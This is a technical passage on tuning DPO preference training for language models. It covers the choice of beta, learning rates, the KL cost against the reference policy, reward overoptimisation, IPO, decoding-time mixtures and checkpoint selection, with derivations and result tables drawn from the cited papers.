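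Tang and colleagues also tested each policy as a classifier, checking whether its margin favoured the preferred response in the original pairs. The offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and the online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy was barely related to win rate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same for DPO, and no strong relationship between training loss and win rate either. A developer can't use accuracy on preference pairs to estimate where a policy would fall on a reward-KL plot.

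*REBEL* compares offline and iterative versions of DPO itself on its smaller models. Offline DPO ended at a KL of 29.6 nats and iterative DPO at 29.7, so their KL penalties are practically equal. Iterative DPO's reward-model score was 1.63 higher, but it had an advantage on this measure because it had trained on labels from that reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, iterative DPO won 47.2% of comparisons with human summaries and offline DPO won 42.7%, a difference of only 0.18 in log-odds. Online sampling probably increased the net gain here, but by much less than the reward-model score suggests.

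New labels from a learned reward model can also help without fully online training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compared offline DPO with RSO, which trains on pairs labelled by a learned reward model. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, served as the true reward. RSO did better than DPO, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the DPO model. A version of RSO that repeated the process in several steps achieved higher reward than ordinary RSO at every KL, so its reward minus the KL penalty was higher for any penalty weight.

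## Setting beta

With perfect data and full optimisation, DPO achieves its largest net gain when the training β equals λ, the weight on KL in the net gain. Neither condition holds in a real run. Errors in what the model learns push the best β above λ, and the optimiser and learning rate can affect the final KL as much as β does.

### The best beta when the learned reward is noisy

Suppose that the true rewards of the reference's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance S. From the preference data, DPO in effect learns a reward for each response that equals the true reward plus an error. Let the errors also be normal, with mean zero and variance E, and independent of the true reward. If training reaches the minimum of its loss, the policy is the reference tilted by the learned reward:

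π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(learned reward / β)

Tilting a normal distribution in this way shifts its mean and leaves its variance unchanged. The mean true reward rises by S/β and the mean error by E/β, so the mean learned reward rises by (S + E)/β. The two policies differ only through the learned reward, so their KL is the KL between two normal distributions with the same variance, which is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

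KL = (S + E) / (2β²)

net gain = S/β − λ(S + E) / (2β²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best training beta:

best β = λ × (1 + E/S)

Without errors this is λ, as before. With λ = 0.5 and S = 1, the results are:

| β | Rise in true reward | Net gain if E = 0 | KL if E = 2 (nats) | Net gain if E = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | +0.89 | 2.67 | 0 |
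| 1 | 1.00 | +0.75 | 1.50 | +0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | +0.56 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | +0.31 | 0.17 | +0.25 |

At β = 0.5, noise turns a net gain of 1 into a net loss of 1. The true reward rises by the same amount with or without noise, but the noisy run has a higher KL cost because it also shifts probability toward responses that only seem better. Raising β to 1.5 restores a net gain of 0.33, the most any policy can achieve using this learned reward. Raising β this way has the same effect as shrinking every learned reward to a third of its distance from the mean, which is the best estimate of the true reward given that much noise, and then training at β = λ.

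As with perfect data, setting β too low does more harm than setting it too high. At twice the best value, the policy achieves three-quarters of the best net gain. At half the best value, its net gain is zero, and below that it is worse than the reference. A developer who sets β equal to λ therefore gets a policy worse than the reference whenever E is greater than S.

A pilot run can give a rough estimate of E/S. This involves sampling several new responses to each prompt from the reference, scoring them with a trusted measure of reward, and correlating those scores with the pilot's implicit reward within each prompt. In this model the squared correlation is S / (S + E), so the best β is λ divided by the squared correlation. A correlation of 0.58 gives 3λ, as in the example. Noise in the trusted scores also lowers the correlation, which makes this estimate of β too high.

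More comparisons would reduce E and bring the best β closer to λ. The calculation assumes that rewards and errors are normally distributed, that S and E are the same for every prompt, and that changing β doesn't change the errors. Its least realistic assumption is that errors are unrelated to true reward. This implies that true reward keeps rising as β falls, but in the summarisation experiments it peaked and then declined. The formula is better evidence that β should exceed λ than for any particular value of β.

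### Why a lower beta can reduce the KL

In the normal model, KL is proportional to 1/β², so lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 should multiply the KL by 25. Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3. He used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by the gradient times the learning rate, with a fixed learning rate of 0.0002. Averaged over five seeds, the final KL was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002, only about 1.5 times the 0.54 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.0005, where the KL should have been highest, it was 0.04.

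The explanation lies in the factor β × σ(−β × margin), which sets the size of each pair's training step. Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when this factor falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for the combined effect of noise in the gradients, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the two equal gives

β / (1 + exp(β × margin)) = τ

margin = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

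The factor starts at β/2, so if β is at most 2τ, the factor is already within the tolerance and training hardly moves the policy. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above this range, the margin first grows with β because the steps are larger, then shrinks because a higher β makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin.

To find the peak, write v for β/τ − 1 and set the derivative of the margin with respect to β to zero. This gives ln v = 1 + 1/v, which holds at v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ. In a fuller version of the HelpSteer3 sweep, the measured margins were highest between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006. The table compares the sweep with the formula at that τ:

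| β | KL per token (nats) | Mean margin on validation pairs | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The formula reproduces the rise and fall of the measured margin but not its height. It gives the margin at which a single pair would stop, whereas the measured margin is a mean over validation pairs, many of which moved much less. At β = 0.0025 the median margin was 87 and the 95th percentile was 708. The runs in the dead zone also moved a little, so its edge isn't sharp. Because τ came from the same sweep, the match in shape checks the formula's consistency but doesn't test its predictions.

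Very different values of β can therefore produce similar KLs. The runs at β = 0.0005 and β = 0.075 both stayed close to the reference, despite the 150-fold difference. The peak will also move if the learning rate, its schedule or the number of steps changes, because all of these affect τ, so a β that gave a suitable KL in one published run may give a very different KL in another.

Moving further from the reference didn't necessarily improve the responses either. Of Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs with nearly equal losses, the one at β = 0.02 had both the lower KL per token and the higher win rate. If the two runs' responses were similar in length, it also had the higher net gain, however heavily KL is weighted.

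### AdamW and the normalised loss

Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of those gradients. Write the gradient as β × h, where h contains everything else. The size of an AdamW update is then

learning rate × average of h / (root mean square of h + ε/β)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. As long as ε/β is small compared with the gradients, β has almost no effect on the step size. Kruzhilov estimates that the step falls to half its full size at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ early in one Qwen run, and at about 10⁻⁵ for a different model and dataset. Common settings, between 0.01 and 0.2, are far above both. In his AdamW runs, policies trained with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed near the reference, while the policy trained with β = 0.001 learned normally.

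AdamW therefore removes the dead zone from the usual range of β, but β still doesn't directly control KL. It starts to slow training on a pair only when the margin is comparable to 1/β. At a margin of 20, the factor σ(−β × margin) has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45 if β is 0.01, and to 0.12 if β is 0.1. Two short runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 could end with much the same KL because neither got far enough for β to matter. The learning rate and the number of steps would have determined how far they moved.

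For developers who want to tune β and the step size separately, Kruzhilov proposes a normalised loss:

normalised loss = (1/β) × ln[(1 + exp(−β × margin)) / 2]

This is the DPO loss minus ln 2, all divided by β, so it has the same minimum. Its gradient has size σ(−β × margin), which starts at 0.5 for any β. If training again stops at a fixed tolerance τ, the margin is (1/β) × ln[(1 − τ)/τ], which falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone or peak.

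With SGD, the normalised loss takes the same steps as standard DPO if its learning rate is β times the standard one. Kruzhilov matched the learning rates this way and found similar length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback, with 49% for both losses at β = 0.01, and 62% and 63% at β = 0.02. The normalised loss therefore makes tuning more convenient but shouldn't be expected to beat a standard run with a well-chosen learning rate. It needs care near β = 0, where it becomes linear and rewards ever larger margins. Kruzhilov found training at that limit less stable than at any positive β.

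### A sweep from 2024

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β on three small models that now count as old. They trained on UltraFeedback for three epochs, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
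| Reference | 7.57% | 8.50% | 4.82% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% | 4.75% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% | 5.00% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% | 5.89% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% | 4.91% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate | 5.52% |

Two well-known DPO models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, had used β = 0.1. For all three models in the sweep, the best value was 0.01 or 0.02, and performance could deteriorate quickly below that value. The evidence is weakest for Qwen2. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with most of the differences in the Qwen2 column.

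The β with the highest win rate may not have the highest net gain. For Mistral, DPO raised the log-odds of winning by about 0.69 at β = 0.1 and by 0.86 at β = 0.01. If each nat of KL subtracts 0.05 from the gain, about 3.5 more nats would cancel the additional 0.17. Liu, Liu and Cohan don't report the KL of either policy, but a tenfold reduction in β could easily add more than that.

Their other measurements show what went wrong at low β. The share of validation pairs in which Mistral gave the preferred response the higher probability rose from 50% at β = 0.1 to 61% at 0.01 and 70% at 0.005, even though the win rate fell between 0.01 and 0.005. Lower values of β also changed the probabilities of individual tokens more extremely. The log-probability of some tokens fell by 10 on average, making them about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most,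 so responses became longer, which usually raises the KL per response.

Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried a loss with no reference policy. With this loss, Mistral's best win rate was 12.8%, and its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO at its best β. Removing the reference term evidently didn't lead to better responses.

In another experiment, they trained the same models but used a stronger model as the reference in the loss. The best β then rose to 1. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the trained Mistral model won 20.3% of comparisons, well above its previous best of 16.3%. But the reference itself won 20.6%, so anyone able to deploy it would have gained nothing from the training. Tulu 2 failed to improve with the same Mistral reference but reached 11.2% with Llama 3 70B, perhaps because Tulu 2 comes from the Llama family. When the reference in the loss isn't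 the model that training started from, the evaluator has to decide which of the two to measure the net gain against.

### Adaptive beta

Some variants of DPO change β during training. *β-DPO* (2024) sets it separately for each batch. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the method as adjusting β according to the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and filtering out outlying pairs to avoid fitting noise.

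*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that a batch-level β depends on the batch size and gives pairs of different quality the same value. Its method, ε-DPO, sets β separately for each pair. It estimates how the model's preference between the two responses would change if β were slightly higher or lower, and adjusts β when that change is consistently in one direction.

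The normal model gives some support to varying β. If the learned reward is noisier on some prompts than on others, E/S differs between prompts, and so does the best β. Varying β between pairs that share a prompt is harder to justify. Suppose responses A, B and C to the same prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 for every pair, the ideal margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, and a policy can satisfy all three. If β is 0.5 for the last pair alone, its ideal margin becomes 4, and no policy can satisfy all three.

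With adaptive methods, the evaluator also has no single β to compare with λ, but can still measure the finished policy's net gain in the same way.

### Changing the effective beta after training

A developer whose policy has moved too far doesn't have to retrain it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to weaken or strengthen the effect of training while generating responses. Let w be the weight on the trained policy. The mixture is

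π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^w

Multiplying the reference policy by (trained policy / reference policy)^w and renormalising gives the reference at w = 0 and the trained policy at w = 1. If the trained policy is the reference tilted by exp(learned reward / β), the new policy is the reference tilted by exp(w × learned reward / β), which is exactly what ideal training would have produced with a beta of β/w.

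The mixture multiplies every margin by w, whether or not the trained policy is ideal. In the earlier two-response example, a quarter-strength mixture reduces a margin of 4 to 1. With a KL penalty of 1 per nat, this raises the net gain from −0.121 to +0.120, the highest possible. In the normal model with E = 2, a one-third mixture turns the run at β = 0.5 into one at β = 1.5, raising the net gain from −1 to +0.33.

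Whether some mixture will beat the reference depends on which of the reference's own responses training made more likely. Let L be the log-ratio ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. For small w, with responses sampled from the reference,

rise in true reward ≈ w × covariance of true reward and L

KL ≈ w² × variance of L / 2

The rise in true reward is proportional to w and the KL to w², so if the covariance is positive, a small enough w gives a positive net gain at any finite λ. The best weight is approximately the covariance divided by the product of λ and the variance. This gives exactly 1/4 in the two-response example and 1/3 in the normal model. An evaluator can estimate the covariance and variance by scoring samples from the reference, calculating both within each prompt and averaging over prompts. For a policy far from its reference, the estimated weight is only a starting point, and the net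 gain may be positive but very small. If the covariance is negative, a small step towards the trained policy lowers the true reward, which suggests keeping the reference.

Computing the mixture over whole responses would require summing over every possible response, so Liu, Guo and colleagues mix the two models one token at a time. Each model produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The method adds w times the trained model's logits to (1 − w) times the reference's and converts the result to probabilities. This only approximates the exact mixture, which would also account for what could follow each token. The KL should therefore be measured on samples from the token-level mixture itself. In their experiments on summarisation, dialogue and reducing factual errors, mixtures behaved much like models retrained at the corresponding β.

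Weights above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy, which is equivalent to lowering β. Liu, Guo and colleagues give an example from Zephyr in which a user asks how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gives instructions, and the trained model advises against it. At w = 10 the model still refuses, but its text starts to lose coherence. At w = 1/6 it declines to condone crime but still offers a general overview. A mixture chosen for its average net gain can weaken a behaviour the developer cares about, so it needs the same safety tests as a newly trained model.

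Running two models doubles the memory and time needed to generate each response. Averaging the models' weights avoids this, but Liu, Guo and colleagues found that it performed worse. They suggest using mixtures to find a promising strength and then retraining only at that value, but the retrained run's KL still has to be checked. In Kruzhilov's SGD sweep, raising β from 0.01 to 0.04 cut the KL per token from 0.54 to 0.13, a factor of about 4 rather than the 16 predicted by the normal model.

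*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct route by training a single model to match the mixture's next-token probabilities, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than the original. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) aims to build an adjustable strength into one model without retraining it or copying a mixture.

### Choosing beta and the learning rate together

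Since β and the learning rate both affect how far a run moves, a sweep over β at one learning rate can be misleading. Suppose the price is 0.05 per nat and four runs give these invented results:

| β | Learning rate | Rise in true reward | KL (nats) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | low | 0.50 | 4 | +0.30 |
| 0.1 | high | 0.80 | 8 | +0.40 |
| 0.01 | low | 0.78 | 10 | +0.28 |
| 0.01 | high | 1.00 | 30 | −0.50 |

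β = 0.01 looks very bad at the high learning rate, but the two values of β are almost equally good at the low rate. A developer who selected by reward alone would choose the last run, which is the only one worse than the reference.

A better sweep compares finished policies by their measured net gain:

1. Fix the price of KL and the unit of reward before training. Set aside one group of prompts for choosing a policy and another for the final measurement.
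2. Choose a wide range of β, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and try at least three learning rates with each. With SGD and the standard loss, scale the learning rates by 1/β so that every β starts with the same step sizes, or use the normalised loss.
3. Save several checkpoints from each run, including early ones.
4. Measure reward and whole-response KL for each checkpoint on the selection prompts, and don't rank runs by their DPO loss.
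5. For the best few checkpoints, also test mixtures with the reference at weights such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If a mixture beats the full policy, the run went too far, and a higher β, a lower learning rate or less training is worth trying.
6. If the best result is at the edge of the range for β or the learning rate, extend the range and repeat.
7. Include the reference as a candidate with a net gain of zero, and keep it if nothing does better.
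8. Measure the chosen policy again on the prompts set aside for the final measurement.

The last step matters more as the sweep grows. If 20 candidates were exactly as good as the reference, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.1, the highest-scoring one would still appear to have a net gain of about 0.19.

Variation between seeds also limits how finely a sweep can distinguish recipes. Over eight seeds of one HelpSteer3 recipe, Kruzhilov's length-controlled win rates had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, or about 0.1 in log-odds. With three seeds for each of two recipes, that variation alone gives the difference between their average rewards a standard error of about 0.08. With a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat, this equals 1.6 nats, so small differences in net gain between neighbouring values of β are rarely worth pursuing.

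## Setting the amount of data and training

Besides β and the learning rate, a developer has to decide how many comparisons to collect and how many updates to make. With 60,000 comparisons and 64 in each batch, one epoch (a full pass through the data) takes about 940 updates. Training for four epochs quadruples the updates but adds no new labels. New comparisons can correct errors in what the model has learned about people's preferences, while repeated updates mostly fit the same labels more closely and usually move the model further from its reference policy.

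In RLHF, developers first train a reward model and then separately choose how hard to optimise against it. In DPO, every update changes both the implicit reward and the policy, so an extra epoch can increase the KL divergence from the reference policy even if the model learns nothing new about preferences.

### More comparisons or more epochs

The best-known measurements predate DPO and come from work on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the true reward rose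 at first and later fell.

With PPO, the rise in true reward followed the curve that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted to DPO. Best-of-N needed a different formula, in which d is again the square root of the KL and a and b are fitted constants:

R = d × (a − b × d)

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, where the KL is about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, where the KL is about 10 nats.

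In the best-of-N formula, subtracting a KL penalty of λd² from the reward replaces b with b + λ, so the best distance d falls from a/(2b) to a/(2(b + λ)). If λ equals b, the net gain is largest at a quarter of the KL at which reward peaks.

More comparisons gave higher true reward and less overoptimisation, although a and b didn't vary cleanly with the amount of data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. To test whether these models had had too few updates, Gao and colleagues trained for four epochs instead of one. This didn't change the true reward, whereas a single epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. This is good evidence that repeated updates can't replace new labels, at least for reward models. In DPO, the three extra epochs would also have changed the policy.

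Surprisingly, true reward in their PPO runs depended only on the KL a policy had reached, and a stronger KL penalty just made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of reward against KL. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for twice as long would about quadruple the KL.

Gao and colleagues also used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of collecting labels in rounds. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and each starts with fresh labels, the final reward is b × d × ln k higher than with one round. On the invented curve used earlier, where a = 0.597 and b = 0.25, training to 16 nats would raise the reward by 1.00 in one round and by 2.39 in four. With a KL penalty of 0.1 per nat, the net gain would go from −0.60 to +0.79. This estimate is probably optimistic,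 because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. In *REBEL*, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by only 0.18 in log-odds at the same KL.

### How much KL the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation SD. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable. People compare M pairs, and the trained policy then picks a suitable response using those comparisons. The base policy, which plays the part of the reference, picks without any information about rewards. If the trained policy may move at most K nats from it, then

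rise in true reward ≤ SD × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the same square-root bound that Mroueh proved. The limit from M comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so the expected reward of each of those is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most SD × √(2 ln n) above the mean.

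Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and favours the highest-ranked suitable one. When K and M are both large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, even if the comparisons contain Bradley-Terry noise.

Their recommendation is to let the KL budget grow like ln(pM). Each tenfold increase in comparisons then justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. This rule has no price of KL in it, but we can add one. Without the data limit, SD × √(2K) − λK is highest when K is SD²/(2λ²). The best budget is whichever is smaller, this figure or ln(1 + 2pM). With SD = 1 and p = 0.1, the upper bounds are:

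| Comparisons | Largest useful KL (nats) | Largest rise in reward | Largest net gain at 0.1 per nat | Largest net gain at 0.5 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 | 3.14 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 | 3.46 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.94 | 3.72 | 1.00 |

With a KL penalty of 0.1 per nat, more data raises the upper bound on net gain, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. At 0.5 per nat, the best policy is 2 nats from the reference however many comparisons there are, so more data can't raise the bound, though it could still help a real run get closer to it.

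In this model, the best achievable reward levels off once K passes the data limit, whereas Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. The results differ because Aouad and colleagues assume the learned reward is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so letting the policy move further never lowers the reward. Real reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar responses. Independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the earlier calculation of the best β, would only slow the rise in true reward, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Once a KL penalty is subtracted, however, moving further for the same reward also lowers the net gain.

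To test their law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They applied best-of-N to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward reached at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by the exponential of the learned reward. Tilting approximates the policy that ideal DPO would produce from that reward.

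For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels and best-of-N, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits clearly support slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker because a line in ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the choices, ln M fit slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest model. The fits for noisy labels explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variance. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) had a statistically significant advantage over ln M for the two larger models.

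The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Each update used 600 comparisons and each model trained for one epoch, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Some of the improvement may come from the extra updates, although the four-epoch test by Gao and colleagues makes it unlikely that they explain all of it. The fits also describe the height of the reward peak, so they support the rule for the KL budget only indirectly. Nobody trained a policy in these tests, and neither best-of-N nor tilting on 8,192 responses can go much beyond 9 nats.

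DPO runs often go much further than that. The Reddit summarisation dataset has about 92,000 comparisons, which in this model support at most 12.1 nats, even if every response suits every prompt. The DPO policies in *REBEL*, trained on the same task, ended 29.6 and 64.3 nats from their references. The model is too simple to prove that the excess was wasted. But Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for similar improvements, and they point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. Such changes add to the KL penalty without improving the responses.

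Developers can't easily estimate p, but the budget depends on its logarithm, so a tenfold error changes the budget by only 2.3 nats. The formula is most useful for spotting a run whose KL is several times what its data could support.

### One-sided labels

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* why DPO training may not stop by itself at a sensible distance from the reference policy, which is a risk with a small dataset. When every recorded comparison between two responses favours the same one, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, as it did in the sentiment experiment. How far the policy moves therefore depends on how long training lasts.

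The labels for a pair can all favour one response even when some people prefer the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time. Three comparisons would all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Many datasets have only one label for each pair, so the labels are always one-sided. In the version of UltraFeedback that Barla and colleagues used, for example, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one was labelled as preferred to one of the others. A language model can't set every margin independently, so labels on similar pairs partly offset one another. With enough epochs, however, a large model can fit individual labels.

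Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less exposed to this problem because developers regularise its separate reward model, which DPO doesn't have. A regularised reward model underfits one-sided labels and gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty still limits, to some extent, how far the policy moves from the reference.

The two-response example shows how quickly this matters. The reference again gives each response 50%, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and both β and the price of KL are 1. People compare the responses once and choose the better one. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the margin m grows at the rate

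dm/dt = σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

Here t is training time, scaled to absorb the learning rate. Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) and integrating from a margin of zero gives

m + exp(m) = 1 + t

| Training time t | Margin | Rise in reward | KL (nats) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.109 | 0.024 | +0.085 |
| 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.231 | 0.111 | +0.120 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.318 | 0.219 | +0.099 |
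| 13.6 | 2.50 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.85 | 0.479 | 0.592 | −0.113 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.499 | 0.685 | −0.186 |

The net gain peaks at t = 2.7, when the margin reaches 1, and falls to zero by t = 13.6. The training loss falls throughout. Stopping at the peak gives the same policy that ideal DPO would reach with unlimited data, so in this case early stopping fully makes up for the missing comparisons.

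It can do so only because the label was right. A single comparison favours the worse response 27% of the time, and training then moves the policy the wrong way. Averaged over both possibilities, the net gain peaks at only 0.026, at about t = 1, and falls to zero by t = 2.6. The best stopping time for a correct label is therefore slightly too late for a developer who doesn't know whether the label is correct.

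With AdamW, the net gain probably disappears sooner after its peak. In the calculation above, the steps shrink as the training loss flattens, but AdamW divides out most of that shrinkage. For a single pair, the margin would then grow by a similar amount at each step, and the net gain would disappear after about 2.5 times as many steps as it took to peak, instead of five times.

### IPO's finite margin and its cost

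Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), one of the methods in the 2024 overoptimisation study, as a remedy. Its objective replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability of beating a response drawn from the data, minus τ times the KL. A probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous preferences don't call for an infinite margin. For each recorded pair, the loss becomes

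IPO loss = (margin − 1/(2τ))²

This loss falls as training raises the margin to 1/(2τ), then rises again if the margin grows further. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contrasts this with the DPO loss, whose minimiser on a finite dataset has no such limit.

In the example with a single comparison, IPO with τ = 1 settles at a margin of 0.5 however long training continues. Its net gain, averaged over correct and incorrect labels, is 0.026, almost exactly the gain from the best stopping time.

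IPO's disadvantage appears with more data. With unlimited comparisons, 73.1% of the labels pull the margin towards +0.5 and 26.9% pull it towards −0.5, so the margin settles at 0.231. IPO's net gain is then 0.051, less than half of DPO's 0.120. Reducing τ to 0.231 moves the final margin to 1 and recovers the full net gain, but using that τ with a single comparison would give a margin of 2.16 and an average net gain of −0.18. The right τ therefore depends on how many labels each pair has, and it isn't in the same unit as β or λ.

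IPO also sets the same target margin for every pair that has a single label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this amplifies the training signal on pairs whose responses differ only slightly in reward and weakens it on pairs with a large difference. Suppose two prompts each have two responses, which the reference policy gives equal probability. The responses differ in reward by 0.2 on the first prompt and by 3 on the second. With a KL coefficient of 1, the ideal margins are 0.2 and 3, but IPO with τ = 0.5 and correct labels gives both pairs a margin of 1. The net gain is −0.065 on the first prompt, where training has gone too far, and 0.58 out of a possible 0.86 on the second.

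A finite margin doesn't guarantee a small KL either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without keeping either one close to its reference value. In the earlier three-response example, the two trained policies had the same margin but KLs of 0.05 and 2.10 nats.

IPO seems to limit the KL better than DPO in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that it generally ended at a lower KL for the same β. Their version of the IPO loss sets the target margin at 1/β instead of 1/(2β), so published settings need checking before reuse.

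### DPO over several epochs

In a 2026 experiment, Barla and colleagues tested the effect of repeated DPO training on more recent models. They trained several models, including Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 64 pairs per batch. They updated only small adapters added to each model, amounting to about 0.5% to 1.5% of its parameters. After every epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared the trained and initial models' responses to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.

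For every model, DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then fell significantly. These win rates are against the reference policy, so they are more useful for calculating net gain than win rates against a third party. Barla and colleagues don't report the KL, but if it kept growing, as it did in the 2024 study, the best net gain came no later than the highest win rate. The experiment used one random seed, so the exact epoch of each peak may not be reliable.

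The PEPO paper also has some indirect evidence on dataset size. PEPO splits the comparisons among several DPO-like models and favours responses that all of them support. Using more than two models made the results worse for Zephyr and Mistral. The paper attributes this to each model's smaller share of the data, but combining more models also makes PEPO more cautious, so the smaller share may not be the only cause.

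### Why validation loss picks the wrong checkpoint

Practitioners often keep the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. Barla and colleagues found that this checkpoint was worse than the one with the highest win rate, and that higher validation loss was associated with better win rates. Liu, Liu and Cohan chose checkpoints by validation loss in their sweep over β, so some of the differences they found may come from that selection method.

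Held-out pairs do reveal when a model has merely memorised its training labels. But a low loss on them shows that β times the margin predicts people's choices well, which is a different goal from a high net gain. Suppose β is 0.1 in the two-response example and the validation set contains unlimited comparisons. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 10, because σ(0.1 × 10) is 73.1%. That is far beyond the margin of 2.5 at which the net gain disappears:

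| Margin | Validation loss | Net gain at price 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.643 | about 0 |
| 10 | 0.582 | −0.193 |

Choosing by validation loss would select the worst policy in the table. In this example, the two criteria agree only when β equals the weight on the KL cost.

Validation loss can also start rising too early, because a few confident mistakes have a large effect on the average. Suppose β × margin is 0.5 on 70% of held-out pairs and −0.5 on the rest, which gives a loss of 0.62. Later in training, β × margin is 2 on 80% of pairs and −4 on the rest. The policy now ranks more pairs correctly, but the loss has risen to 0.91.

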